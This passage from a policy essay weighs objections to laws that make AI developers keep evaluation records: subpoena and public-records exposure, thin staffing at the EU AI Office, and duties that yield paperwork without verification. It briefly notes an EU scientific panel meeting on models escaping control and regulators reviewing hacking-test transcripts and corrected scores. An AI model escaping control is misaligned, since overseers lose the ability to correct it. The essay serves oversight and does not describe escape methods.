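Critics of compulsory records point out that others can try to obtain any record the law makes a company keep. A plaintiff can subpoena it. A government could seize the transcripts of a hacking test to learn the methods in them. A company that expects this may write less down or keep frank discussions out of its files.

The risk is present even without these laws, because a court can demand whatever records exist. Financial auditors have kept working papers under that threat for decades. Legislators can reduce the risk by limiting how records can be used. The European Commission, for example, allows parties to use documents from its files only in the proceedings concerned and in related cases under the AI Act. Such a limit wouldn't bind another country's government, so officials should read the most dangerous transcripts where they are held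 instead of collecting copies.

Public-records laws are a separate concern because they let anyone request records an agency holds. California exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risks from these requests. Illinois also exempts certain sensitive information, according to *Illinois advances AI safety bill with new oversight requirements*. EU institutions can refuse a request if disclosure would harm commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure.

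These exemptions address the security objection, but they also stop reporters and researchers from checking how well the regulator does its job. California partly makes up for this by requiring its emergency office to publish anonymised, combined information about incidents every year, starting in 2027. The EU could publish similar figures on its requests, such as how many it sent, how many answers were complete and how often it looked at transcripts.

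### Whether officials can read the logs

A regulator may get access to 300 transcripts but have no one who can interpret them. According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, about 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety. They supervise every frontier developer that sells in Europe. The Hugging Face investigation alone took three people six days.

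The European Commission can draw on the expertise of a 60-member scientific panel, which includes specialists in technical auditing, according to the Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The members have signed confidentiality declarations, and in October they held a special meeting on models escaping control, according to the Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Panel members can evaluate models on the Commission's behalf, and the panel can ask the Commission to request information from a developer.

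Borrowed experts only partly meet the objection, because most panel members have other jobs and reading logs is slow work. California and Illinois have a harder problem, because their laws send reports to emergency agencies set up for fires and floods. Illinois partly avoids this by making the developer hire the specialist. A small office can also learn a lot by asking narrow questions. An official who requests the original scores, the changed scores and 28 randomly chosen transcripts needs a few days and one person who understands hacking tests.

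### Duties that produce only paperwork

The current laws are most open to the objection that they generate documents without testing any claims. The American laws let each developer write its own safety framework and then require the developer to follow it. This rewards vagueness, because a developer that promises "appropriate testing" will pass an audit that a developer with a precise promise might fail.

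Europe has a similar weakness. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and researchers including Stuart Russell complain that the most demanding obligations depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify evaluation results and to follow its requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market.

Defenders of the laws can reply that a developer that gives the AI Office a misleading account of a test now risks a fine of 3% of its turnover, whereas before August it risked only embarrassment. An auditor can also check evidence of a developer's controls without judging the science, such as whether the developer kept the logs of excluded attempts and whether anyone reviewed the failures as well as the successes. The European Commission says it prefers to begin with technical discussions, which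 have led developers to improve their practices without being ordered to.

The amount of paperwork a requirement creates depends on what the developer must provide. Asking a developer to "describe your evaluation process" invites a long answer from its legal department. If regulators instead request the list of every run, the original and corrected scores, the scoring code and a random sample of transcripts, a developer that kept proper records can answer more briefly, while one that didn't will find it very hard to answer at all.
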